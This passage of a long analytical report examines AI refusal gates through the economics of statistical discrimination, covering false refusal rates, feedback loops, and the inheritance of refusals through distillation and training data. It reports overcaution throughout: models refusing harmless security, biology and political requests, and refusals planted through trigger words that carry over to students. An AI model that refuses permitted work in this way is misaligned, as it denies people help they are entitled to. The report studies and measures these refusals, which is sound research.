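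In the running example, a refusal carries about 0.12 bits of information about whether a harmless asker is a defender, so the gate would fail such a test if security work were a protected trait. The measure doesn't show whether the refusals prevented any harm, a question that would arise only when the company tried to justify them.

### The same rule or the same error rate

In that example, the gate treats identical messages the same way, but it refuses 60 per cent of defenders' harmless requests and 5 per cent of other people's. Whether this is equal treatment depends on whether equality means treating identical messages alike or refusing both groups' harmless requests at the same rate.

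Suppose a gate refuses a share a of messages with alarming wording and a share b of those without it, whoever sends them. If a group uses alarming wording in a share q of its harmless requests, then

false refusal rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

For two groups with shares q₁ and q₂, the difference in false refusal rates is

(q₁ − q₂) × (a − b)

The difference in false refusal rates is zero only if both groups use the wording equally often or the wording doesn't affect the gate's decisions. Here the difference is (0.60 − 0.05) × (1 − 0), or 55 percentage points. If a gate relies on wording and applies the same rule to these two groups, their false refusal rates will differ.

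The table shows two ways to equalise the rates.

| Rule | Defenders' harmless requests refused (of 900) | Others' harmless requests refused (of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all alarming wording | 540 | 450 |
| Lower the defenders' rate to 5 per cent | 45 | 450 |
| Raise the others' rate to 60 per cent | 540 | 5,400 |

Raising the others' rate adds 4,950 false refusals without helping any defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being treated worse than one should be. Refusing more of the others' requests addresses only the first kind, because an analyst with an infected server is still refused.

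Lowering the defenders' rate means answering 11 out of 12 of their alarming messages while refusing the same messages from everyone else. This can be fair if defenders' messages are less likely to be harmful, because the gate then uses better information. Verified access is based on this reasoning.

The standards conflict more sharply when alarming wording carries the same risk in both groups. Suppose two groups each send 2,000 harmless requests, of which 1,200 from the first group and 100 from the second have alarming wording. In each group, one in 13 requests with alarming wording is harmful. If the gate refuses every request with alarming wording, the false refusal rate is 60 per cent for the first group and 5 per cent for the second. To bring the first group down to 5 per cent, the gate would have to answer 1,100 more of its harmless requests and about 92 harmful ones, while still refusing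 equally risky requests from the second group.

That trade reduces the total cost only if the cost ratio is below 12, and in that case the gate should answer alarming messages from both groups. Equalizing the false refusal rates here therefore always causes either extra harm or needless refusals.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes proofs that several notions of fairness can't all hold at once. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. As Lippert-Rasmussen explains in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, critics objected that it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black offenders than for white ones. Some defenders replied that fairness requires only calibration, meaning that a given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group. Lippert-Rasmussen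 isn't persuaded, because in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration is unfair bias.

For refusals, treating equally risky requests the same way is the better default, because otherwise some people are refused while others whose requests carry the same risk are not. But unequal false refusal rates still matter, because they show who is wrongly refused more often when the gate lacks information, and therefore whose requests most deserve a closer look.

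### When the harm is very large

Suppose a gate refuses 10,000 legitimate requests from virologists each year, and each refusal wastes an hour. Together, the virologists lose about five years of full-time work annually. If the gate also reduces the annual chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents 100 deaths a year on average. The virologists bear almost the whole burden, but it is hard to believe that they could reasonably demand the gate's removal.

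The people an attack would kill have a claim to fair treatment too. Each of them would lose their life, which is a much stronger complaint than a virologist's over some lost hours, so the gate looks justified even if we compare individual complaints instead of adding up everyone's losses. Refusing gardeners' questions about roses as well would spread the burden more evenly, but it wouldn't make an attack any less likely.

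Large stakes do less to justify using a proxy when it is a protected trait. According to the Harvard note, the Supreme Court has allowed for racial classifications where physical safety in prisons is at risk, but only as a narrow exception. Starr points out that preventing deaths from drunk driving was surely an important aim, yet it didn't save Oklahoma's law. Refusing pathogen questions only from people with foreign-sounding names would insult thousands of harmless users and leave other attackers free to ask. Refusing dangerous protocols to everyone without special access avoids that insult.

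Even when a burden is justified, the provider has obligations to the people who bear it. If virologists lose time for everyone's safety, the provider should give them a workable way to prove who they are, tell them when it is withholding an answer, and narrow the restriction when it can. Starr warns that false claims flourish once people accept statistical excuses. This warning applies especially to rare catastrophes, because nobody can tell from years without an attack whether the restriction prevented one.

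## How proxy refusals entrench themselves

Everyday refusals have a similar problem. When a model refuses a question about malware, the developer never learns what the asker would have done with the answer, so a false refusal leaves little evidence that it was false. Economists have shown that unprejudiced employers can keep underrating a group for the same reason. A false refusal might also persist because later models copy it, or because users react in ways that make it look justified. The theory behind these possibilities is fairly solid, but there is much less evidence that they happen in language models.

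### Learning only from answered requests

An employer learns how good workers are by hiring them, so it learns nothing about the applicants it rejects. A developer gets the same one-sided feedback from a gate, because it can observe outcomes only for requests the gate let through. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) analyzes how this kind of feedback can affect a hiring market.

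In their model, firms take turns to hire one worker each, and they share records of past hires. A firm sees a candidate's characteristics, such as test scores, before hiring, but sees the candidate's skill only afterwards. With a single characteristic, the relationship is

skill = group's weight × characteristic + random error

Firms don't know the weights, so they estimate them from past hires. They estimate a separate weight for each group because the same score or reference letter might mean different things in different groups. Then they hire whoever has the highest estimated skill. The two groups in the model are identical, including their weight, so any lasting difference in treatment comes from how firms learn.

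Suppose the first few hires from the smaller group happen to do badly. Firms then underrate the group and hire its candidate only when everyone from the larger group looks worse. If each rival has a one-in-four chance of looking worse, a candidate with one rival gets the job a quarter of the time, and firms soon discover their mistake. With ten rivals, the candidate gets the job only about once in a million rounds, because all ten have to look worse. Komiyama and Noda call the result "perpetual underestimation", meaning that no firm hires anyone from the group after an initial sampling period.

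The loss is the skill that firms miss out on compared with always hiring the best candidate. When one candidate from each group applies in each round, the expected loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so four times as many hires roughly doubles it. When there are N firms and the larger group has more than log₂ N candidates (about 10 for 1,000 firms) for every one from the smaller group, the expected loss grows much faster, roughly in proportion to N, because there is always a real chance of perpetual underestimation.

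This proof doesn't apply directly to refusals. Each firm in the model can hire only one person, so a strong candidate from the larger group displaces one from the smaller group. A gate can answer every request, so one person's harmless question doesn't displace anyone else's. But a gate can still keep refusing harmless requests, because refusing them prevents the evidence that would show the mistake from appearing.

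For example, suppose that one in 200 requests containing a certain phrase is harmful, and that answering a harmful request is 60 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The model should answer these requests, since the odds of harm are 1 to 199, well below the threshold of 1 to 60. The developer doesn't know this, so it lets the model answer 100 of them and checks how many were harmful. About 9 per cent of samples of 100 would contain two or more harmful requests. Two in 100 means odds of 1 to 49, so a developer who drew such a sample would start refusing. It would then observe no more outcomes, and its estimate would stay at 2 per cent or higher. If chance had instead made a dangerous phrase look safe, the developer would have kept answering, and further harm could have corrected the estimate.

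Rare phrases are probably the most vulnerable to this problem. The developer has fewer examples of them, so its early estimates are less accurate, and it has less reason to spend a reviewer's time on them.

Unlike an employer, a developer can reread the requests its model refused, and it can tell that a question about killing a frozen program was harmless without observing an outcome. Anthropic's replacement biology classifier shows how much can be achieved with better rules and examples. Rereading doesn't help with the malware analyst's request, though, because the developer still can't see what the analyst would have done with an answer.

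A developer also learns less from answering a request than an employer learns from hiring someone. An employer can watch a new worker for months, but a developer rarely finds out what a user did after the chat, though it may see a suspicious follow-up message or receive a complaint from a victim. Developers can therefore also fail to notice when a model answers a request it should have refused, which makes the bias towards strictness weaker than the example suggests.

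Komiyama and Noda's main remedy is to give groups the benefit of the doubt while data are scarce. The employer judges each candidate by the highest skill plausible given the evidence, and a government subsidy makes this worthwhile. A gate applying this remedy would judge requests by the lowest plausible risk. Two harmful requests in 100 are consistent with a true rate as low as 0.24 per cent, or odds of about 1 to 400, so the gate in the example would keep answering. As evidence accumulated, the range of plausible rates would narrow and the phrase would get less benefit of the doubt.

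The subsidy can also be temporary. Komiyama and Noda show that the government can stop paying once firms have enough data on the smaller group, because ordinary variation between candidates is then enough to keep firms learning. They reach a similar conclusion about the Rooney Rule, a practice from American football that requires employers to interview at least one candidate from each group. The rule can prevent perpetual underestimation, but if it is permanent, a better candidate sometimes loses an interview. For a gate, the closest equivalent to an interview is a more careful check of a flagged request before refusing it.

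A developer can't safely experiment like this with questions about pathogens. One-sided feedback is therefore hardest to overcome on the most dangerous topics, and a mistaken refusal there could last a long time even if the developer reviews its gate carefully.

No published study seems to have traced a false refusal to this process. Outsiders would find that hard to do because they can't see what developers learn from answered requests. But refusals in general do seem to change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues over time. Tests on models from OpenAI and DeepSeek detected changes in company policy, including some the companies hadn't announced. These changes might have been responses to complaints or competition rather than to evidence about harm. Still,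 they make it unlikely that most refusals are permanent, even if a model can keep wrongly refusing a rare phrase while the policy around it changes.

### Refusals in the next model's training data

Replacing a gate doesn't necessarily remove its mistakes, because developers use older models to write and filter training data for newer ones. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduces RefuseWeb, for which models turned harmful web pages into conversations where an assistant refuses a request and explains why. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, researchers had Google's Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 refusals and redirections, because an earlier model had complied with too many harmful requests. A commenter on the post *base llms refuse too* points out that Alibaba trained Qwen2 partly on text written by Qwen1.5 models and also used Qwen1.5 models to filter the data.

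Such filters may do little to remove false refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) explains that people who build training data for safety classifiers often get their harmless replies from models that tend to refuse harmful prompts. Nearly all refusals in the data are then labeled harmless, so a classifier can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. Even without this shortcut, a classifier that checked only for harm would have no reason to reject a needless refusal, such as a refusal to discuss roses, because the refusal is harmless.

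In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues show how training data can become unbalanced. They wanted the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. To make training examples, they instructed the model to refuse harmful prompts and kept the replies that a second model confirmed as refusals. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (about 20 per cent) had produced no usable refusal and would normally have been left out of the training data. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79.

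The missing examples were refusals of harmful requests, so this gap can't explain why a model would refuse harmless ones. Filling the gap made the shortage of harmless examples more obvious. When López-Ávila and colleagues used retries to fill the gaps and trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals, its refusal rate rose from 9 to 85 per cent on the targeted political prompts and from 2 to 74 per cent on XSTest's harmless prompts.

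They then mixed in about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers. The table compares answers from an outside collection with answers that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and a second model checked. In the "borrowed refusals" rows, each prompt without a usable refusal received a general one written for a different prompt.

| Refusals in the training data | Answers to harmless prompts | XSTest safe prompts refused (per cent) |
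|---|---|---|
| One attempt, failures dropped | From outside | 15.2 |
| One attempt, failures dropped | The model's own | 5.2 |
| Failures given borrowed refusals | From outside | 25.2 |
| Failures given borrowed refusals | The model's own | 4.4 |

When the answers came from outside, the more complete set of refusals led to more false refusals, but this difference disappeared when the answers were the model's own. López-Ávila and colleagues also added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful political prompts. This cut refusals of similar new harmless prompts from 33 to 4 per cent, while refusals of the corresponding harmful prompts fell only from 92 to 88 per cent. Xue and colleagues found much the same pattern with their matched examples, although López-Ávila's experiments cover one topic and mainly one model.

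Training on the model's own answers could, however, perpetuate its false refusals. If the model refuses a harmless prompt, it produces no answer to train on, so that prompt drops out of the harmless examples. The next model gets fewer corrections on the requests that this one gets wrong. López-Ávila and colleagues lost very few prompts this way, keeping 4,954 of 5,000, but they started with a model that rarely made false refusals. A model that refused 74 per cent of harmless prompts would provide usable answers to only 260 out of 1,000.

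Nobody seems to have followed this loop through several generations of models, so how far it goes is conjecture. A developer could interrupt it by retrying the refused prompts, getting answers from a different model, or deliberately collecting refused prompts, as *FalseReject* did.

### Whether students copy a teacher's refusals

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", allows a more direct test of inheritance. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids many political questions. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models didn't flag as harmful. R1 refused some outright, but it answered most with a stock statement praising or supporting China's position.

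DeepSeek had already trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1. These models learned a good deal of R1's skill at mathematics and coding, but they censored only 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the same prompts. This suggests that models trained on another model's outputs do not automatically pick up its refusals.

Naseh and colleagues then tested how censored replies in training data affect a model. They added censored replies about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a version of Qwen-2.5-7B on the mixture. Thirty such replies were enough to make the model censor its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it began to censor other sensitive topics too. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those scores wouldn't have noticed the problem.

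Ten censored replies produced a censorship rate of 82 per cent. When all ten used the same refusal sentence, the rate rose to 98.5 per cent. This fits Kim and Kim's results on repeated stock refusals.

A student model may also learn a refusal that doesn't appear in its training data, but this seems to require access to more than the teacher's text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse prompts that contained certain trigger words and to behave normally otherwise. With the trigger that transferred best, the teachers refused 99 or 100 per cent of prompts, while students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused at most 3 per cent.

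Other students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. After training this way on ordinary instructions, with no examples of the triggered refusal, they refused between 19 and 85.5 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. The teacher's probabilities apparently carried information about the refusal that its text didn't. A company that distils its own models can use these probabilities, whereas an outsider who copies a chatbot through its website usually gets only text. Accidental inheritance is therefore more likely within a company's own line of models, though the evidence comes from Mansurov and colleagues' test of an artificial trigger in small models.

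Several other results suggest that students don't automatically inherit a teacher's refusals. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students didn't refuse excessively. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can even weaken refusals that a student already had. In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), students gave new stereotyped answers mostly where the teacher had refused, because the students' training data contained almost no refusals.

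Safety classifiers don't necessarily get stricter when developers distil them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares a small classifier with its teacher, Meta's Llama Guard 3. The student blocked 23 of 600 harmless texts, and the teacher blocked 29. The difference is too small to show an improvement, but there is no sign that errors accumulate.

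In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that a more general kind of caution can pass from one model to another through ordinary answers. They trained one teacher model to avoid harming people when making business decisions and another to accept such harm. Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and student models learned from those answers, which contained no refusals. One student chose the safer option 59 per cent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 per cent after learning from the other.

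The students showed no consistent difference in their refusals of harmful requests, but their teachers hardly differed either. On one standard test, the teachers complied with 5.0 and 5.5 per cent of harmful requests. The result therefore doesn't show whether refusals pass from teacher to student.

There is limited evidence that models pick up over-refusal from other models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports severe over-refusal of harmless ethics prompts in distilled reasoning models, but it doesn't establish that they copied this from their teachers. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes false refusals by SafeLM, a model whose early training included model-written refusals. SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, and it refused to help advertise nappies because they were a children's product. These are only two examples, and the models that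 wrote the training data might have answered both requests.

Once a model has learned to refuse a topic, later training may not remove the refusals completely. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained a version of R1 to remove its political censorship, and it appeared to have succeeded when the model was tested on a fixed set of questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) used an automated search for refused topics instead of a fixed list and found many refusals that still reflected Chinese censorship.

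A new model therefore picks up refusals easily when its training data include them, and much less reliably when the data don't. Developers include refusals on purpose, so the model could well pick up any false ones among them too. But nobody seems to have traced a commercial model's false refusals to its successor and shown that they came through the training data.

### When explaining yourself doesn't pay

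Users can help keep a false refusal in place by adapting to it. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built an influential model of a similar process among workers. In the model, two groups of workers start out identical. Workers decide whether to acquire the skills for a demanding, better-paid job, and employers then decide whom to give it to.

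An employer sees a worker's group and a test score. It gives the worker the better job when

r ≥ [(1 − π) / π] × φ

Here π is the share of the group that the employer believes to be qualified, and r is the gain from promoting a qualified worker divided by the loss from promoting an unqualified one. The likelihood ratio φ is the rate at which unqualified workers get a given score divided by the rate at which qualified workers get it. Higher scores have a lower φ, so the employer sets a pass mark, which is the same kind of rule as a gate's threshold. The mark is lower for a group that the employer believes has a larger share of qualified workers.

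A worker pays the cost of training, c, when

c ≤ ω × (chance of passing if qualified − chance of passing if unqualified)

where ω is what the better job is worth to the worker. Training does little for someone who faces a very high pass mark, because even qualified people will probably fail. It also does little if the mark is so low that nearly everyone passes.

The model settles down when employers' beliefs are correct:

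π = share of the group that trains when employers set the pass mark that suits π

A value of π that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, because acting on the belief makes it true. Coate and Loury prove that if some pass mark would lead more workers to train than employers need to justify that mark, then under mild conditions there are at least two fixed points above zero. Employers can then think highly of one group and poorly of the other and be right about both, although the groups started out the same. Employers and workers would both be better off at the higher fixed point.

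For a gate, the closest equivalent to training is supplying context, such as pasting in a security alert before asking about malware. Suppose that context raises a harmless asker's chance of an answer from 0.2 to 0.9. Context is then worth supplying if the burden of doing so is less than 0.7 of the answer's value. If that burden is spread evenly among askers from zero to the answer's full value, 70 per cent of them will supply context. If the gate ignores context, their chance stays at 0.2 and they have no reason to supply it.

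The developer similarly has to decide whether to check flagged messages for context. Suppose that checking a message is 0.07 times as bad as a false refusal, and leave harmful askers aside. If a harmless message includes context, checking raises its chance of an answer by 0.7, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of the messages include context. The developer is therefore right not to check if nobody supplies context, but right to check if 70 per cent do. Both patterns sustain themselves, although nearly everyone would prefer the one in which the developer checks for context.

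However, training makes a worker skilled, whereas giving context only shows that someone is harmless. Employers in Coate and Loury's low fixed point correctly believe that fewer members of the group are qualified, but an analyst who gives up explaining is as harmless as before, so refusing them is still a mistake.

This difference also changes the effect of a more lenient policy. Coate and Loury show that forcing employers to promote both groups at the same rate can backfire, because employers may lower the pass mark for the group they think is less qualified, and its members may then see less need to train. If a gate raised the chance of answering a request without context from 0.2 to 0.8, only 10 per cent of askers would still find it worth supplying context. That would mostly save people some typing. Losing the context would matter only if the gate needed it to identify harmful requests.

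Models sometimes treat an explanation as suspicious. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused requests more often when the requests included a claim of authorisation. The post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small, 100-item test in which models had to rewrite harmful queries as safe ones. Although the task was harmless, mentioning safety research increased refusals for some of the Claude and Gemini models tested. An honest person who notices this will leave the explanation out next time.

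In the earlier example, 40 harmful and 99 harmless requests included a claim of good purpose, so the odds of harm were about 1 to 2.5. If honest people learn that the claim makes refusal more likely, and only 20 harmless requests still include it alongside the same 40 harmful ones, the odds become 2 to 1. Treating the claim as suspicious has then made the suspicion accurate, as happens with employers' beliefs in Coate and Loury's model. Whether this has happened among real users is unknown, and depends on who makes such claims and how they respond to refusals.

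In Coate and Loury's main model, no single employer can escape the low fixed point, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury add that an employer dealing with its own workers could experiment with different standards. A large chatbot provider can do the same, because it deals with its own users. It can make sure that context helps, tell users so, and see whether they start to provide it. A small company that installs another company's classifier has less control over it, and its users may have learned their habits elsewhere.

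### Who leaves and who rewords

Users can also stop asking or take their questions to another service. In the 10,000-request example, 80 harmful and 990 harmless requests have alarming wording, so 7.5 per cent of the requests that the gate refuses are harmful. If refusals drive away harmless users and their 990 requests fall to 200, the harmful share rises to 28.6 per cent. The gate then looks better justified, although its rule hasn't changed and it stops no more harm than before.

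Harmful users may also react by dropping the alarming words. The next table shows both reactions. The gain from refusing is the harm prevented minus the loss to harmless people who still ask, counting each false refusal as one unit.

| Who still uses the wording | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful share (per cent) | Gain from refusing at cost ratio 10 | Gain from refusing at cost ratio 100 |
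|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80 | 990 | 7.5 | −190 | 7,010 |
| Most harmless users have left | 80 | 200 | 28.6 | 600 | 7,800 |
| Most harmful users have reworded | 9 | 990 | 0.9 | −900 | −90 |
| Both | 9 | 200 | 4.3 | −110 | 700 |

At a cost ratio of 10, the gate is a mistake while everyone stays but becomes worthwhile after most harmless users have left. A developer that starts by answering will therefore have a pool in which answering is right, while one that starts by refusing may drive away enough harmless users to make refusing right for those who remain. With these numbers, either policy can sustain itself at any cost ratio between 2.5 and about 12, provided that harmless users come back when the gate relaxes. The pool is invented, but the calculation shows that a proxy can be accurate partly because of the refusals based on it.

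The calculation for the remaining pool leaves out the people who left. If a harmful answer counts as much as 100 false refusals, the developer's records would show a total loss of 2,200, from 20 harmful answers and 200 false refusals. If leaving is as bad for each of the other 790 askers as a refusal was, the true loss is still 2,990. It could be higher, because someone who leaves over a malware question may also stop using the service for harmless requests that it would have answered.

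Rewording by attackers has the opposite effect. If answering a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing on the wording stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 10 of the 100 harmful requests still contain it. Because rewording is so easy, this could happen faster than harmless users leave. But if only 200 harmless requests remain, refusing on the wording stays worthwhile until fewer than two harmful requests use it. The loss of harmless users can therefore keep the refusals worthwhile after attackers have mostly learned to avoid the wording.

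The best evidence on switching comes from LMArena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and choose the better reply. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used these choices to estimate how refusals affect which models people prefer and whether they send risky prompts at all. They found that companies' closed models gave better answers than open models and had larger market shares, but also refused more. Those refusals helped weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could increase the closed models' market share.

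This supports the idea that refusals push some demand towards more permissive models. But LMArena users compare replies side by side at no charge, which is much easier than moving a company's work to another provider. The estimates also cover risky prompts in general, which can come from harmless or harmful users. If half of each group left, 495 harmless and 40 harmful requests would remain, and the harmful share would still be 7.5 per cent. The gate would look more justified only if harmless users left at a higher rate than harmful ones, and the study doesn't show that they do.

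Losing customers can also lead a developer to correct its gate. A developer that sees security firms moving to a more permissive rival has a commercial reason to find out which refusals drove them away. But if it looks only at its refusal records, it could mistake the loss of those customers for an improvement in the gate, because false refusals would have fallen from 990 to 200.

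## How to tell a justified proxy from an unjustified one

A developer can't tell from refusal records alone whether its gate is justified. It also needs to know why the gate is stricter with some requests than with others. Economists have the same difficulty when they study employers, because an employer who dislikes a group and one who merely misjudges it can make the same decisions.

### One gap, three explanations

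Bohren and colleagues call this an identification problem and show how it arises in a simple model of hiring. An employer sees each applicant's score on a noisy test and hires those whose expected productivity reaches a certain bar. The score she requires from a member of a group is

required score = bar + (N / S) × (bar − believed group average)

where S is the variance of productivity within the group and N is the variance of the test's noise.

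In one example, N / S is 0.25, and the employer requires a score of 6.25 from group M and 6.75 from group F. Her bar for M is 6, and she believes M averages 5. The table shows three possible explanations for the higher score she requires from F.

| Explanation | Her bar for F | F's average, as she believes | F's true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Accurate belief | 6 | 3 | 3 |
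| Mistaken belief | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Her decisions are the same in every row. Suppose a researcher learns that F really averages 4.5 and assumes that the employer knows this too. The researcher will calculate that the employer's bar for F is 6.3 and conclude that she dislikes the group, when she has only misjudged it. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination from ten economics journals. Nearly half tried to separate dislike from statistical discrimination, but only seven tested whether beliefs about the groups were accurate.

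Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the odds that a question about lock-picking is harmful are 1 to 200, and answering a harmful one is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Under the threshold rule, the gate should answer. If it refuses, it may be behaving as if the odds were 1 to 50, or it may be using the right odds but behaving as if a harmful answer were 300 times as bad as a false refusal.

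### Measuring beliefs and correcting them

Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the explanations. In it, 589 people from the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers, who each saw 20 profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each person. The profiles listed age, gender, country and trivia such as a favourite film. Employers earned one cent for every question their worker had answered correctly, so a gap in wages can be compared with a gap in scores.

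The employers then guessed each group's average score. Finally, the researchers told them the true averages and asked for offers on ten more profiles.

| Comparison | Gap in offers (cents) | Gap in true scores | Gap employers believed in | Gap in offers after correction (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 | 1.69 |
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | 0.65 | −2.72 | −1.07 |
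| Younger minus older | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 0.13 |

Americans scored slightly higher than Indians but received lower offers. The employers thought that Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, which more than explains the gap in offers. When they learned how the two groups had actually scored, the gap halved. Someone who saw only the offers and scores, and didn't know about this mistaken belief, would conclude that the employers disliked Americans.

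The same correction widened the gap between men and women, because the employers had underestimated the difference in scores. Correct information can therefore make a decision-maker stricter with a group. If a developer gave its gate accurate base rates, the gate might likewise refuse some topics more often.

After the correction, employers offered Indians more than Americans, although the Indians had scored lower. Some employers may have had a real preference, or they may not have fully believed the figures. We can't tell which, because the experiment didn't measure beliefs a second time. Small gaps also don't show much. Employers offered tea drinkers half a cent more than coffee drinkers, though probably few of them had views on tea drinkers' mathematical ability.

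Bohren and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require asking anyone about beliefs. The researcher gives the employer several scores for each applicant instead of one. In the example with groups M and F, averaging four scores would cut the gap in required scores from 0.5 to about 0.13 if the gap came from a belief, but only to about 0.43 if it came from dislike. The extra scores must be of the same kind as the original, and the method can't distinguish accurate beliefs from mistaken ones.

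The probability of harm that a gate assigns to a request is harder to measure. Many classifiers produce a score, and a developer can check whether 2 per cent of the requests that score 2 per cent are harmful. A researcher can ask a language model how many of 1,000 people sending a message would mean harm, but its answer may have little to do with why it refuses. The internal harm signal described in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* might be a better guide.

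### Changing one feature

The simplest test is to change one feature of a request and see whether the refusal rate changes. Economists test employers in a similar way, by sending them identical résumés under different names. The test can show that a gate uses that feature if the researcher rules out random variation, as Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita did by also replacing an unimportant word.

However, the test can't show why the gate uses the feature. Bohren and colleagues prove that even a researcher who knew the exact score an employer required from each group couldn't rule out dislike, accurate belief or mistaken belief as the reason. Replacing a harmless protein's name with a toxin's may well change the risk, in which case the gate should respond.

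What a test holds constant also matters. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of a lender that avoids minority borrowers by avoiding their neighbourhoods. Comparing borrowers within each neighbourhood would show no discrimination. Similarly, a test that changed only a user's stated religion could miss a gate that reacts to the word "mosque".

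Results may also depend on the instructions that surround the request. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative sets of instructions on 36 of their biology prompts. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 points. A test with bare instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves inside a hospital's chatbot.

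### Benchmarks and the missing base rate

A benchmark of harmless prompts measures how often a gate refuses them, but it can't show whether the gate stops enough attacks to justify those refusals. The competition requests that Campbell and colleagues studied came from real work, but they were all harmless too. A gate that refused 10 per cent of them might be stopping many attacks elsewhere or none.

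Including risky prompts in a benchmark helps show whether a model's refusals of harmless ones are justified. Weidener and colleagues included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those. Their main index, Youden's J, is the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower on it than earlier versions, and its extra caution did not make it better at detecting the riskiest requests. This is about as strong a sign of unjustified refusals as a benchmark can give.

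J still doesn't account for the base rate or for how serious one kind of error is relative to the other. In the 10,000-request example, the gate that refuses on wording stops 80 per cent of harmful requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so its J is 0.7. Suppose another gate stops 50 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones, so its J is 0.49. The table shows each gate's gain over answering everything, counting a false refusal as one unit.

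| Gate | J | Gain at cost ratio 10 | Gain at cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses on wording | 0.70 | −190 | 7,010 |
| Refuses less often | 0.49 | 401 | 4,901 |

At a cost ratio of 10, the gate with the lower J is better, and the gate with the higher J does more harm than good. J is guaranteed to rank gates correctly only when the cost ratio equals the odds against harm, which is 99 in this pool.

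Counting only full refusals can also hide how a model responds. Nine of the 18 frontier models that Weidener and colleagues assessed for this tended to hedge on the riskiest requests but help anyway. That could be a sensible partial answer or a failure, depending on how much the help would add to an attacker's abilities, which a refusal count doesn't measure.

### Comparing reliance with evidence

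The weight a gate should give a proxy depends on how well the proxy predicts harm. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, compared the weight models gave with the weight they should have given in a different task, where models chose which of two simulated patients should get priority.

Each patient had a list of numbers. Some of these numbers always predicted how sick the patient was, while others varied with the patient's group, which the model never saw. Wu and Xiao controlled how well the group-linked numbers predicted sickness. They gave each model 80 example patients with risk scores, then replaced one patient's group-linked numbers with those the same patient would have had in the other group. They defined reliance as the resulting change in the probability that the model chose that patient.

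For comparison, they fitted a standard statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, to the same 80 examples. The weight it gave the group-linked numbers shows how much weight the examples justified.

When those numbers predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance was zero. It was about 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Wu and Xiao then made the numbers more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. A model whose reliance rose as much as the regression's would have a slope of 1. The average slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, so they hardly adjusted. Repeated measurements on GPT gave a slope of 0.28, with a wide margin of error.

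DeepSeek's results show why a test that only changes a feature can mislead. Its reliance on the numbers was 24 points when they were useless and 21 points when a reliance of 23 points was justified. The two results are similar, even though the reliance was wholly unjustified in the first case and about right in the second.

Part of the excess came from how the prompt displayed the numbers. Wu and Xiao sorted the useless values into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary letter codes. The information was the same, but reliance was 5 to 17 points higher with the ordered labels. For DeepSeek, the difference could have been chance. The models seem to have read a higher level as a greater need. A gate might make a similar mistake with an account's "risk tier" if the tier didn't predict misuse.

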